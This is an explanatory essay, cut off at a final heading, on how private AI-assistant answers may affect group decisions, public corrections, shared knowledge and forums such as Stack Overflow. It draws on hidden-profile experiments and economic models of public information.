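Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla meet to decide whether to speak for or against closing the street. All three care about the street as a whole and give every fact the same weight. Each has seven accurate facts from an assistant.

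| | Ana | Ben | Carla | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For closing it | Less noise; a loading bay; more people walking past the shops | Less noise; less exhaust; a safer walk to school | Less noise; parking for residents only; a shared car to hire | 7 facts |
| For leaving it open | The bus keeps its route; permits stay cheap; no roadworks; no extra traffic in side streets | The same four | The same four | 4 facts |
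| Balance | 4 to 3 for leaving it open | 4 to 3 for leaving it open | 4 to 3 for leaving it open | 7 to 4 for closing it |

All three arrive in favour of leaving the street open and could vote for it unanimously without discussion. If each first shared the two facts that the others lack, they would all change their minds. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile* because the group can identify the best option only by combining its members' facts.

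The numbers in the table follow an example in Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, the experiment that started this line of research. Students read about three invented candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Going by other students' ratings of the facts, candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. (That is all "best" means here.)

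In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the rest, each member got ten facts about each candidate, including two that no one else in the group had. The researchers split up A's eight good points so that each member saw only two of them, along with all four of A's bad points. In one version they also hid most of B's bad points, so that members would lean towards B. In another they tried to divide the members between B and C. The researchers warned all the students in the instructions that the others might have different information.

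| | Students who preferred A before talking | Students who preferred A after talking | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Divided facts, most members lean to B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Divided facts, members split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Across both kinds of divided group, only 18% chose A, the best candidate, even though each group had all the facts it needed. Discussion moved people slightly further from A. The seven divided groups that did choose A all included at least two members who had preferred A from the start, so discussion probably wasn't why even those groups chose correctly.

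### Why the talk goes over old ground

Part of the explanation is chance. Suppose each neighbour has a one in three chance of mentioning any given fact they know in the time available. A fact that all three know then comes up 70% of the time, since any of them can raise it, but a fact that only one of them knows comes up 33% of the time. Ana hasn't heard four of the facts in favour of closing the street. She has to hear at least two of them before closing comes out ahead, and the chance of that is only 41%.

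Stasser and Titus give people's existing preferences as a second cause. People more easily remember the facts that support what they already prefer, and they may feel that a discussion is the place to argue for it. All three neighbours would then bring up the bus and the roadworks, and nobody would have a reason to mention the shared car.

Stasser and Titus compared what the students could remember before and after the discussion, but didn't record what they said. They found that in the divided groups, the discussion mostly reminded members of the winner's good points, which they already knew. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, examined what groups actually discussed. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts they had in common, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed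 affected how well they decided.

The 1985 result held up in a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012). Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater share of the time on what everyone knew. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, the amount of unique information a group pooled correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, while the share of the discussion spent on unique information correlated at only 0.25.

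That difference suggests that groups fail more because they stop too early than because they talk about the wrong things. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) reach the same conclusion in *Process gains in group decision making*. Groups seem to be held back by pooling too little information overall, not by a bias towards shared facts. The street example fits this. If the neighbours talk for long enough that each person has a two in three chance of mentioning any fact they know, Ana's chance of hearing at least two new reasons for closing rises from 41% to 89%, although shared facts still come up more often than unshared ones.

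However, Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would still choose wrongly after sharing all their information, because people judge new facts in light of the preferences they started with.

### Would AI answers hide the best option?

These experiments are a severe test because the researchers arranged the facts to mislead. Facts that people pick up at random don't usually make the best option look worse than the others. Stasser and Titus describe a milder case, in which each member gets three of the seven points for one option and two of the four for the other. Everyone then prefers the better option both before and after the discussion, so it hardly matters how well they pool their facts. Answers that differ by chance will often be like this, so neighbours who never compare answers may still make a good decision.

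Tailored answers could be worse, as the table shows. The closure has a different advantage for each kind of resident, while its drawbacks affect nearly everyone. An assistant that tells a shopkeeper about loading bays and a father about exhaust fumes, and mentions the drawbacks to both, unintentionally produces a hidden profile, even though every answer is accurate and leads with what its reader most wants to know. The case is plausible because many public projects have drawbacks that everyone hears about and benefits that only particular people look for, but how often it occurs with real assistants would have to be measured.

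### What helps people pool what they know

Some remedies are easy to apply. Nicholson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which groups that exchanged facts before stating their preferences found the best option 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that started with their preferences. So Ana, Ben and Carla would do well to share what they've each read before any of them gives an opinion. Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and think of reasons why, which improved both the exchange of information and the decision.

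It also helps if the members of a group know who holds which information. Nicholson and colleagues list this among the measures that improved both information exchange and decisions in past experiments, and private answers make it the hardest of those measures to apply. Ana could ask Ben useful questions when she knew which newsletter he read. If she doesn't know that his assistant tailors its answers, or that it left out the loading bay by chance, she doesn't know what to ask him, and both may assume they have read the same thing.

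Conversation can partly make up for the lack of a shared source when people know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three the evidence in a criminal case. When all the members had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers tended to tally their opinions. This is more encouraging for neighbors on a street than for a whole city, where most of the people who have to decide together are strangers.

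Disagreement can also help, though the evidence is mixed. Stasser and Titus expected the groups split between B and C to search harder, but saw no sign of it. In the later and larger *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. They found that groups whose members disagreed beforehand decided better, mostly because they discussed the case more intensely. If that is right, the worst starting point is a group whose members have different facts but the same opinion. Accurate private answers could create such groups if they bring people's opinions together, as some of the writers on convergence expect, while leaving them with different facts.

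People can pool information very well when the task makes the gaps obvious. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), three people each looked at a picture of one side of a Lego structure and had to tell a fourth how to build it. Only one of the ten groups is reported as failing, after 54 minutes, and the other nine took about seven minutes on average. Each person knew that their picture showed only part of the structure. But an assistant's answer about the street plan seems complete, and Ana can't tell from it that Ben has two facts she needs.

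### From one conversation to a whole population

Three neighbours who pool everything they know create common ground only among themselves. A street of 30 households has 435 pairs of neighbours, and a chat between Ana and Ben covers only one. If Ben passes the news on to Carla, Ana still doesn't know that Carla has it. Putting the whole street into one group chat isn't an obvious solution either. Tausczik and Huang ran a hidden-profile task in online discussions of between 4 and 32 people, and participants in the medium-sized discussions did best.

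Ye and colleagues used a computer simulation to study how common ground might spread through a population by talk alone. It has 500 simulated people, each with about six contacts, some of whom also know one another. There is one matter on which several options compete, such as which slang word to use. For each option, every person has a number between −1 and +1 that stands for how sure they are that other people know it. At each step the program picks a sender at random, and one of the sender's contacts as the receiver:

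1. The sender offers one option, favouring those that other people seem to know. The chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(5x), where x is the sender's certainty about it. With two options at 0.2 and 0, the sender offers the first 73% of the time.
2. The receiver accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), where x is now the receiver's certainty. That comes to 50% for someone neutral and 88% for someone at 0.4.
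3. The response may or may not reach the sender. If it doesn't, the sender has to interpret the silence, as anything from a rejection (−1) to an acceptance (+1).
4. Both then adjust. The sender moves a fifth of the way towards the response. A sender at 0.5 goes up to 0.6 after an acceptance, down to 0.2 after a rejection, and down to 0.4 after a silence that seems neutral. A receiver who accepted moves a fifth of the way towards +1, and one who rejected stays put. Receivers also become a little less sure of every option they did not hear.

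After many steps, the researchers looked for groups of people with nearly the same picture of what others know and counted each group as a separate common ground. The table gives the average count over 100 runs.

| | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 response in 10 goes missing, and silence counts as rejection | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Half go missing, and silence counts as neutral | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 11.2 |
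| Half go missing, and silence counts as acceptance | 2.5 | 5.1 | None | None |

The first row is meant to resemble face-to-face conversation, where blank looks are rare and unwelcome, and the second is meant to resemble online conversation. "None" means that more than 30% of the people belonged to no group because too few others saw things as they did.

When silence doesn't count as rejection, more options lead to more fragmentation. Even when only one response in ten is missing, the average with 16 options rises from 1.4 separate common grounds to 11.8 if people treat silence as neutral. A single common ground emerges most reliably when half of all responses go missing and senders take every silence as a rejection. Under those conditions, every run with two, four or eight options ended with exactly one common ground, because so much apparent rejection quickly eliminates the other options.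 The remaining option is no better than the rest, since all options in the model are equally good.

Common ground also forms slowly in the simulation. In one run with 16 options and the face-to-face settings, people were still split into several local groups after three million steps, by which time each had been the sender about 6,000 times. Steps don't translate into days, and the speed depends on parameters the researchers chose. But a population that has to act within days can hardly rely on this process, when a public announcement could establish common ground in a minute.

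Ye and colleagues discuss conversation in person and on online platforms but don't discuss AI assistants, so applying their work to assistants is an inference. The 16 options in their model are rivals, which makes them closer to the different names and framings that assistants can give to the same thing, as when one answer calls the plan a traffic scheme and another calls it a safer street. The options can't stand for 16 facts about the plan, because learning one fact doesn't make people doubt that others know another. Ana can learn about the loading bay, for example, and still be just as sure that people know about the hearing.

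On that reading, fragmentation would be more likely if assistants framed public matters in many ways than if they all used the same few framings, which is a point in favour of convergence. Similar private answers could leave people with fewer versions to sort out once they start talking, though they don't create common ground by themselves.

The results on silence apply more directly to people than to assistants. If Ana mentions the "safer street" in the neighbours' group chat and nobody replies, she may conclude that everyone knows what she means. Her assistant will probably start using the phrase as soon as she does, which could make it feel familiar to her but is no evidence that the neighbours understand it.

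### Do the conversations still happen?

In all this work, the researchers made sure that conversations happened. Stasser and Titus put students in a room and asked for a decision, and in the simulation by Ye and colleagues, someone starts a conversation at every step. People who use assistants have to start their own conversations, and neither kind of study can show whether they talk less about the news or ask each other fewer questions than they would without assistants.

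Assistants could plausibly lead people to talk to each other less or more. If Ana asks her assistant for the date of the hearing instead of asking Ben, she still learns the date, but she doesn't learn that Ben knows it, and he doesn't learn that she is interested. On the other hand, people who have just learned something have more to talk about. In the American experiment with real news, a few articles set off a burst of posts. Those articles were public, though, and someone with a private answer may be less sure that anyone else wants to discuss it. Settling the question would require counting actual conversations among people with and without an assistant, preferably with the assistants assigned at random.

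Neighbours could talk as often as before but about different things, so counting their conversations would not be enough. They might argue about the plan as much as ever but stop asking each other simple questions, such as when the hearing is. That question is the easiest one to put to an assistant, but neighbours who no longer ask each other lose the easiest way to discover that they are both thinking of going.

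## What happens to corrections and the public record when people rely on private answers?

Suppose the council's plan lets disabled residents apply by the end of the month for a pass to drive through the closed street. If the local paper's article leaves this out, a reader who knows about the pass can write in, and the paper can print a correction for the same readers. If an assistant leaves it out of Carla's answer, nobody who knows about the pass will see the answer and point out the omission. Carla has no reason to doubt the answer, because everything in it is true.

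Assistants also depend on pages that people write and maintain. People do much of this work unpaid, on forums where they ask and answer questions in public, and they may do less of it once they can ask an assistant in private.

### The advert that the teacher never sees

Before people used AI assistants, targeted online advertising already hid harmful adverts from the people most likely to report them, as Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argued in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021). Advertising watchdogs have mostly relied on complaints, and the people who complain are seldom the ones an advert harms. A teacher might report a fashion advert that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies, or a financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme. They can see these adverts in a printed newspaper because every reader gets the same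 page. Online, the advertiser can show the fashion advert only to teenagers, so the teacher can't report it.

Epistemic fragmentation occurs when people don't know what information others see. It differs from a filter bubble, in which a person gets too narrow a range of views. A teacher who sees a wide variety of adverts isn't in a filter bubble, but she may still not know which adverts her pupils see.

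Milano and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from the content itself from harm that depends on who gets it. Either kind can come from showing people something or from leaving it out:

| | What a person is shown | What a person isn't shown |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from content | An advert makes a false claim or uses a racist stereotype | A vital public health announcement |
| Harm from context | An advert for fatty food goes to children | Adverts for local jobs, when the person is looking for work |

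Even if every answer is accurate, harms other than false claims remain possible. Leaving out the pass makes no difference to most people on the street, but it matters a great deal to a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. A reviewer who didn't know who had asked would find nothing wrong with the answer.

A common remedy is to tell people how and why an advertiser targeted them. Milano and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people who agree with a sexist stereotype won't object to it, and nobody can notice a job advert they were never shown. Even a full explanation of the adverts a woman did see wouldn't tell her that men saw better-paid jobs.

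The other common remedy is for a regulator to monitor what people are shown. Britain's advertising watchdog, for example, has used automated profiles that pose as children. But to find out what people are missing, a regulator needs to know which groups to check and what each was shown, and collecting those records raises privacy problems. Central monitoring also leaves the platform and the regulator to decide what counts as harmful, although the public's view of that changes over time.

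In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl add that people often need to compare experiences before they can say what is wrong. They give the example of Carmita Wood, who had no name for what had happened to her at work until she spoke to Lin Farley at Cornell University. Farley and her students had been comparing their own experiences of unwanted advances and came up with the term "sexual harassment". Milano and Prunkl also accept that fragmentation is sometimes welcome, since people can explore an idea more freely when nobody is watching.

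Milano and colleagues propose four ways to give citizens a part in oversight:

1. *Coarser targeting.* Advertisers may use only broad categories, or must let some people outside the target group see the advert too.
2. *Quotas.* Only a limited share of the adverts a person sees may be targeted.
3. *A ban* on targeted advertising.
4. *A rebuilt public forum.* Volunteers share what platforms show them, or platforms publish statistics on which groups see what.

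They don't think any of these would be enough alone. Coarser targeting protects privacy more than it reduces fragmentation, and a ban achieves little if the pages around the adverts are personalized too. The Markup, a news organization, tried the fourth approach. It planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what they were shown, but Facebook moved to shut the project down, citing privacy.

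The fourth approach carries over best to AI assistants. People want answers that fit their questions, and quotas and bans would take much of that away. A ban on personalization would also not remove the differences between answers that arise by chance, which the audits of repeated questions found to be large.

### Two thousand readers or one

Suppose one person in 200 knows about the pass. If 2,000 people read the newspaper article that leaves it out, about ten of them can spot the omission, and at least one almost certainly can. A single letter is then enough to get a correction to everybody. Because the printed correction is public, readers can also assume that others now know about the pass.

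If 2,000 people ask an assistant instead, and every answer leaves out the pass, about ten of them can again spot the omission. But each of the ten sees it only in their own answer. If they point it out, the assistant will probably add the pass, but only in that conversation, with someone who already knew about it. The other 1,990 won't hear about the correction unless the company acts on the feedback.

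The comparison with advertising has limits, because a user can do things that the target of an advert can't. Carla can ask her assistant whether there are any exemptions, or show its answer to Ben. The teacher can ask an assistant the questions her pupils are likely to ask, although what it remembers about her may affect the answers. Also, an advertiser may profit from choosing who sees an advert, but nobody is likely to profit if Carla doesn't hear about the pass.

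How much these checks help depends on why the fact is missing. If each answer independently has a 50% chance of omitting the pass, at least one of three answers will mention it 87.5% of the time, so comparing answers with two neighbours works well. If every assistant relies on the same council summary, and the summary doesn't mention the pass, comparing even a hundred answers won't help. People can catch omissions most easily when answers differ, so the convergence that some writers hope for would make shared omissions harder to find.

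### When the sources change and nobody is told

An assistant's answers can also change because it has started using different sources. *Invisible Source Skew* (2026), by the legal scholar Kate Klonick and the researcher Renée DiResta, describes how ChatGPT began citing Reddit less that August. Until 7 August, Reddit accounted for 3.83% of ChatGPT's citations, one of the largest shares of any website, according to Promptwatch, a company that tracks them. A week later, its share had dropped below 1%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why. Reddit's share had also fallen in September 2025, from about 10% to about 2%, and outside analysts spent weeks trying to explain it. One theory was that this happened because Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time.

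These figures come from a commercial tracker, and a change in citations doesn't make any answer false. But suppose Ana asked about the street in July and got an answer based partly on residents' posts, while Ben asked in late August and got one based only on official pages. They may notice that their answers differ, but they can't find out that the assistant changed its sources in between.

Klonick and DiResta point out that every edit and every argument between editors on Wikipedia is public, so people can see its mistakes and biases and dispute them. Newspapers and libraries weren't neutral either, but a reader could usually tell who had selected the material.

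A system for corrections can fail without users of other assistants noticing. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's models write, had apparently not updated an article since 24 April, and more than 13,000 suggested edits were waiting for a decision. Other AI systems kept citing it, and one estimate put the number of citations at about 356,000. Someone who sees a Grokipedia claim in ChatGPT's answer can't tell that readers have already tried to correct it. This case goes beyond accurate answers, because out-of-date articles lead to false answers as well as incomplete ones.

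### A model in which good advice destroys knowledge

Private answers could also reduce the supply of new public knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar built a mathematical model of how this might happen. It works as follows:

1. People need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. An investor needs *general knowledge*, such as how shares and bonds work, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as how much risk she can afford.
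2. Learning takes effort, and the same effort produces both kinds. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own program and also learns something that would help other programmers. The community pools what its members learn in this way.
3. People make the effort for their own benefit. Each person's contribution to the pool is too small to affect her own decisions, so she ignores its value to others when she decides how hard to work. Economists call this kind of side benefit an externality, and here it is a *learning externality*.
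4. General knowledge goes out of date, as new diseases and new financial products appear. A community has to keep adding to it just to stay where it is.
5. An AI system gives each person accurate advice about her own case. That was the part of learning that paid off for her, so she makes less effort and adds less to the pool.
6. As general knowledge shrinks, people can do less with what they learn about their own case. They therefore make even less effort.

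In the model, general knowledge is a number X, which measures how precisely the community knows the facts that matter to everyone. If people add an amount u in one period, the stock in the next period follows from

1/X(next) = 1/(X + u) + Σ²,

where Σ² stands for how much the world changes in between. Take Σ² = 1. A stock of 0.5 then stays at 0.5 if people keep adding 0.5. If accurate AI advice halves what they add, to 0.25, the stock falls to 0.43 in the next period, and it would eventually settle at 0.39 if they went on adding 0.25. But they won't, because of step 6. With less general knowledge they make less effort, so the stock falls further.

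Whether general knowledge ever stops falling depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Economists measure this by the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. In the model, the critical value is 4. If general knowledge is already scarce and falls to a quarter of its level, the payoff from effort halves. The amount people need to add to keep the stock steady falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to a sixteenth. If the elasticity is lower, effort falls by less, and general knowledge settles at a reduced level. If it is higher, people no longer do enough to maintain what is left.

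When the elasticity is above 4, there is a threshold for the accuracy of AI advice above which general knowledge falls to zero, however much the community had at first. Acemoglu and colleagues call this *knowledge collapse*. Below the threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, but one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. More accurate advice raises the tipping point.

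The model holds the AI system's accuracy fixed, so the system doesn't get worse during a collapse. People still get excellent advice about their own cases, but they no longer know enough to use it.

This also explains why more accurate advice can leave people worse off. At first, people gain more from better advice than they lose from the decline in general knowledge. But once the advice is nearly always right, more accuracy adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less of it is left. Welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls, even when the elasticity is below 4 and there is no sudden collapse.

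For communities that pool knowledge among very many people, the best level of accuracy in the mathematical model is ε/(ε + 1) times the collapse threshold, where ε is the elasticity. The threshold exists only if ε is above 4, so the best level is always more than 80% of the way to collapse. A regulator who aimed for it would have little room for error, and nobody knows the true elasticity.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that regulators in their model could do best by suspending AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently capping how accurate that advice can be. Kallel and El Louadi reply in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle even to define the accuracy they wanted to limit.

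### What would prevent the collapse

A collapse requires people to respond very strongly to incentives, with an elasticity above 4. At that level, halving the payoff from effort makes people cut their effort by about 94% or more. Kallel and El Louadi regard this elasticity as the crucial unknown, because Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure it. Doctors and lawyers are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers, since they have licences, reputations and legal liability to consider, but people who need a quick fix for a spreadsheet may well stop.

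The model also assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. That is a reasonable simplification for a doctor, who can do little with a list of symptoms if she doesn't understand the disease. It fits the street example less well, because Ana can use the hearing date without knowing anything about traffic planning.

In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that it already does, and cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. An assistant can also make sharing easier, for example by helping a programmer turn a one-off fix into documentation. In another version, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that machines supply a steady flow of new general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still shrinks as private advice gets more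 accurate. In a third version, AI also helps people pool what they know. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy rises, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

In the model, better pooling by itself always helps. It increases general knowledge, which gives people more reason to learn. The MIT Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), mentions public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples.

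Kallel and El Louadi say it would count against the theory if people used the time AI saves them to solve harder problems and shared the solutions publicly, because general knowledge could then grow.

The model covers how much people know but not what they know about one another. In practice, one act often adds to both. When a programmer posts a solution on a public forum, for example, she adds to what people can learn and gives them a page they can all point to.

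### The emptying of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer each other's questions, has the clearest record of such a decline. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
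| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the real decline is probably even steeper.

The number of questions asked on the site had fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation. But the decline sped up, from about 7% a year between the peak and November 2022 to about 71% a year since then. At the earlier rate, programmers would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

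It would be wrong to attribute the entire difference to AI. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators, and that Stack Overflow considers the number of questions a poor measure. A forum's decline can also reinforce itself, because people stop asking if fewer experts are there to answer. Del Rio-Chanona and co-authors compared Stack Overflow with other websites to produce the best-known estimate of AI's own effect, a 25% drop within six months of ChatGPT's release. Still, neither moderation nor a self-reinforcing decline easily explains why the drop sped up so sharply just when programmers got another place to ask.

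The loss matters less if people had already answered the missing questions many times. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to less than 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined most on popular topics, where models had the most text to learn from. The researchers found no similar shift in topics between 2019 and 2022, which suggests that AI was responsible.

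Hard questions became rarer as the total number of questions shrank. Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes is true only of the shares of hard and easy questions. If their percentages applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. A programmer with an unusual problem would find far fewer recent discussions of anything like it.

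Declines on smaller sites are harder to attribute to AI assistants. On a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, the number of questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to almost thirteen. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that cryptocurrency markets also slumped in 2022 and 2023. An earlier slump, in which AI assistants played no part, had cut the number of questions by 64%.

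Kallel and El Louadi point out that the missing discussions may simply have moved to private chats and company wikis. In that case, people may know as much as before, and the model's prediction would be wrong. But the move would still reduce common ground. If two programmers solve the same problem in separate chats, neither knows that the other has the solution, and a third programmer can't correct it.

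### Reddit, Wikipedia and the news

People still ask each other for help in some public forums. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that offer practical advice on subjects such as law, money and health with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and again a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities. The increase could be due to chance, but the data rule out a relative decline of more than 3.4%.

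The researchers then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. They often found differences as large as those other studies had attributed to AI, because posting levels in different kinds of community had been diverging for years. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18% relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate. This is a good reason for caution about the 25% estimate for Stack Overflow. It gives much less reason to doubt that AI contributed to the later collapse, which is far larger than any earlier drift on the site.

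The main comparison covers only the first six months of ChatGPT, when few people used it. AI may also send some people towards public discussions. A study of Google's AI Overviews, cited by Ibrahim and Zaki, found that the overviews increased comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes but had no detectable effect on the number of posts.

Ana's neighbours need help with problems more like leases and taxes than programming, so Reddit may be a better guide to their behaviour than Stack Overflow. A programmer can also immediately test an assistant's fix, whereas someone with a legal problem may want to hear from a person who has been through it.

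The evidence points to a smaller change for Wikipedia. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Lyu and co-authors, report that people read and wrote fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effect on contributions as bounded. Even a drop in reading alone could affect corrections, because fewer people would have the chance to spot mistakes.

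News sites have lost readers too, but mostly for reasons other than AI. The decline in the Reuters Institute's surveys since 2020 is larger than the share of people who use an AI assistant for news, and most of those people still get news elsewhere. AI Overviews reach many more people, but they seldom appear for searches on trending topics. However, these surveys can miss part of the effect, because someone who opens a news site every week still counts as a reader even if she now reads a summary instead of five of its articles.

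## When does a shared source make collective judgement worse?

A newspaper's correction reaches all its readers, but until then they all share the mistake. Some mistakes can't be corrected in time because nobody can check them yet. Suppose the council's consultants forecast that closing the street will send 360 extra cars a day into the side streets. Even if the local paper reports the forecast accurately, the forecast may be wrong. If it is wrong and all the residents rely on it, they will all be wrong in the same direction. If they rely on different sources, some will guess too high and others too low, and their average may be close to the truth.

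The best argument for having less information in common is that a shared source can make collective judgement worse. This argument applies even to a source that treats everyone fairly, unlike the complaint that the broadcasters of the 1960s shut out dissenting voices.

### Too much weight on what everyone has seen

*Social Value of Public Information*, by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002), turns part of this argument into a mathematical model. They were thinking of central banks, whose announcements everyone in financial markets follows, but the model also applies to the street.

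Each resident sends the council an estimate of the extra traffic. They have all seen the consultants' forecast, and each has also made a private estimate from watching the road. They want to be right, but they also want their answers to be close to the others', because nobody wants to seem unreasonable.

1. The *precision* of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Call the precision of the forecast a and that of each private estimate b. All the errors are independent of one another.
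2. A resident who only wanted to be right would give the forecast a weight of a/(a + b), and her own estimate the rest.
3. If matching the others has weight r and being right has weight 1 − r, the best figure to write is (1 − r) times what she expects the truth to be, plus r times what she expects the others to write on average.
4. The forecast is a better guide to what the others will write than her own estimate is, because they have all seen it. In equilibrium, everyone therefore gives it a weight of a/(a + b(1 − r)).

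With a = b = 1 and r = 0.5, that weight is 2/3, whereas the most accurate estimate would use 1/2. If Ben's own estimate is 300 cars and the forecast is 360, his best guess at the truth is 330, so he expects the others' private estimates to average 330 too. If they put two thirds of the weight on the forecast, they will write 350 on average. Ben's best figure is then 340, halfway between 330 and 350. He gets the same figure by putting two thirds of the weight on the forecast himself.

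In a large group, the private errors cancel out, but the forecast's error doesn't. If the true figure is 300 cars, the forecast is 60 too high. Residents who cared only about accuracy would write 330 on average, which is 30 too high. These residents write 340 on average, which is 40 too high, even though each has responded sensibly to the others.

Beliefs about what others believe pull people towards the forecast. Ben thinks the truth is 330, expects the others to think it is 345 on average, and expects them to put one another's average estimate at 352.5. Each further step gets closer to the forecast of 360. This chain of expectations makes a public announcement very useful for getting people to a hearing, but it also makes a bad announcement hard to disregard.

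Morris and Shin measure the harm by how far people's figures are from the truth. Matching other people's figures doesn't count towards welfare in their model, because whoever gains by being closer to the crowd does so at someone else's expense. The table applies their formulas to residents who care strongly about matching (r = 0.75) and whose private estimates have a precision of 1.

| Precision of the forecast | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared error |
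|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | None | None | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

A very poor forecast leaves these residents worse off than no forecast. More precise private information, however, always helps in this model. Morris and Shin add that people who rely less on their private information also have less reason to gather it.

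### How bad does the public source have to be?

Svensson (2006), in a comment with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, accepts the model but argues, as the last rows of the table suggest, that it supports openness. More public precision lowers welfare only if r is above 1/2 and b/a is above 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)). That threshold is lowest when r is 3/4, where it equals 8, and it is 10⅔ when r is 5/8 or 7/8. So for more public precision to do harm, the public source has to be at least eight times less precise than one person's private information. Svensson thinks this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private person does. He also shows that a public source as precise as one person's private information is always better than none.

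In their reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions. They point out that a public source needs a precision of b(2r − 1) to be better than nothing, which is close to b when people care about little except matching. They also give an example in which the public source shares an error with people's private information. A central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains that error, or a less precise one that doesn't. With one plausible set of numbers, the less precise estimate leads to a smaller average squared error (0.35 against 0.39). Svensson replies that the best estimate does better with numbers he considers more sensible. James and Lawler (2007), however, find in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger if the central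 bank can also act on the economy directly.

Consultants with traffic counters are unlikely to be eight times less precise than Ben watching the street from his window. But Ana may know much more than they do about whether her own customers come by car. If she plays down what she knows because the published forecast is that trade will hold up, the council loses the best evidence it could get about her shop.

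Ana and Ben both gain by turning up at the hearing together, so the assumption so far that matching is worth nothing to society does not hold there. Angeletos and Pavan (2004), in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, studied a case in which each investor earns more when the others invest more. Investors again rely on public information, but less than would be best for everyone, because they ignore how their own investment benefits others. In this case, more precise public information always raises welfare, even when it makes total investment fluctuate more, but more precise private information can lower welfare by making people's expectations differ.

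The exception is when investing pays off only if enough others invest, so that everybody investing and nobody investing are both stable outcomes. If people would otherwise settle on the bad outcome, some noise in the public information can help by making it harder for them to coordinate. In a later, more general paper, *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) conclude that public information can do harm in Morris and Shin's model only because coordination there is socially undesirable.

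### Three judges or one

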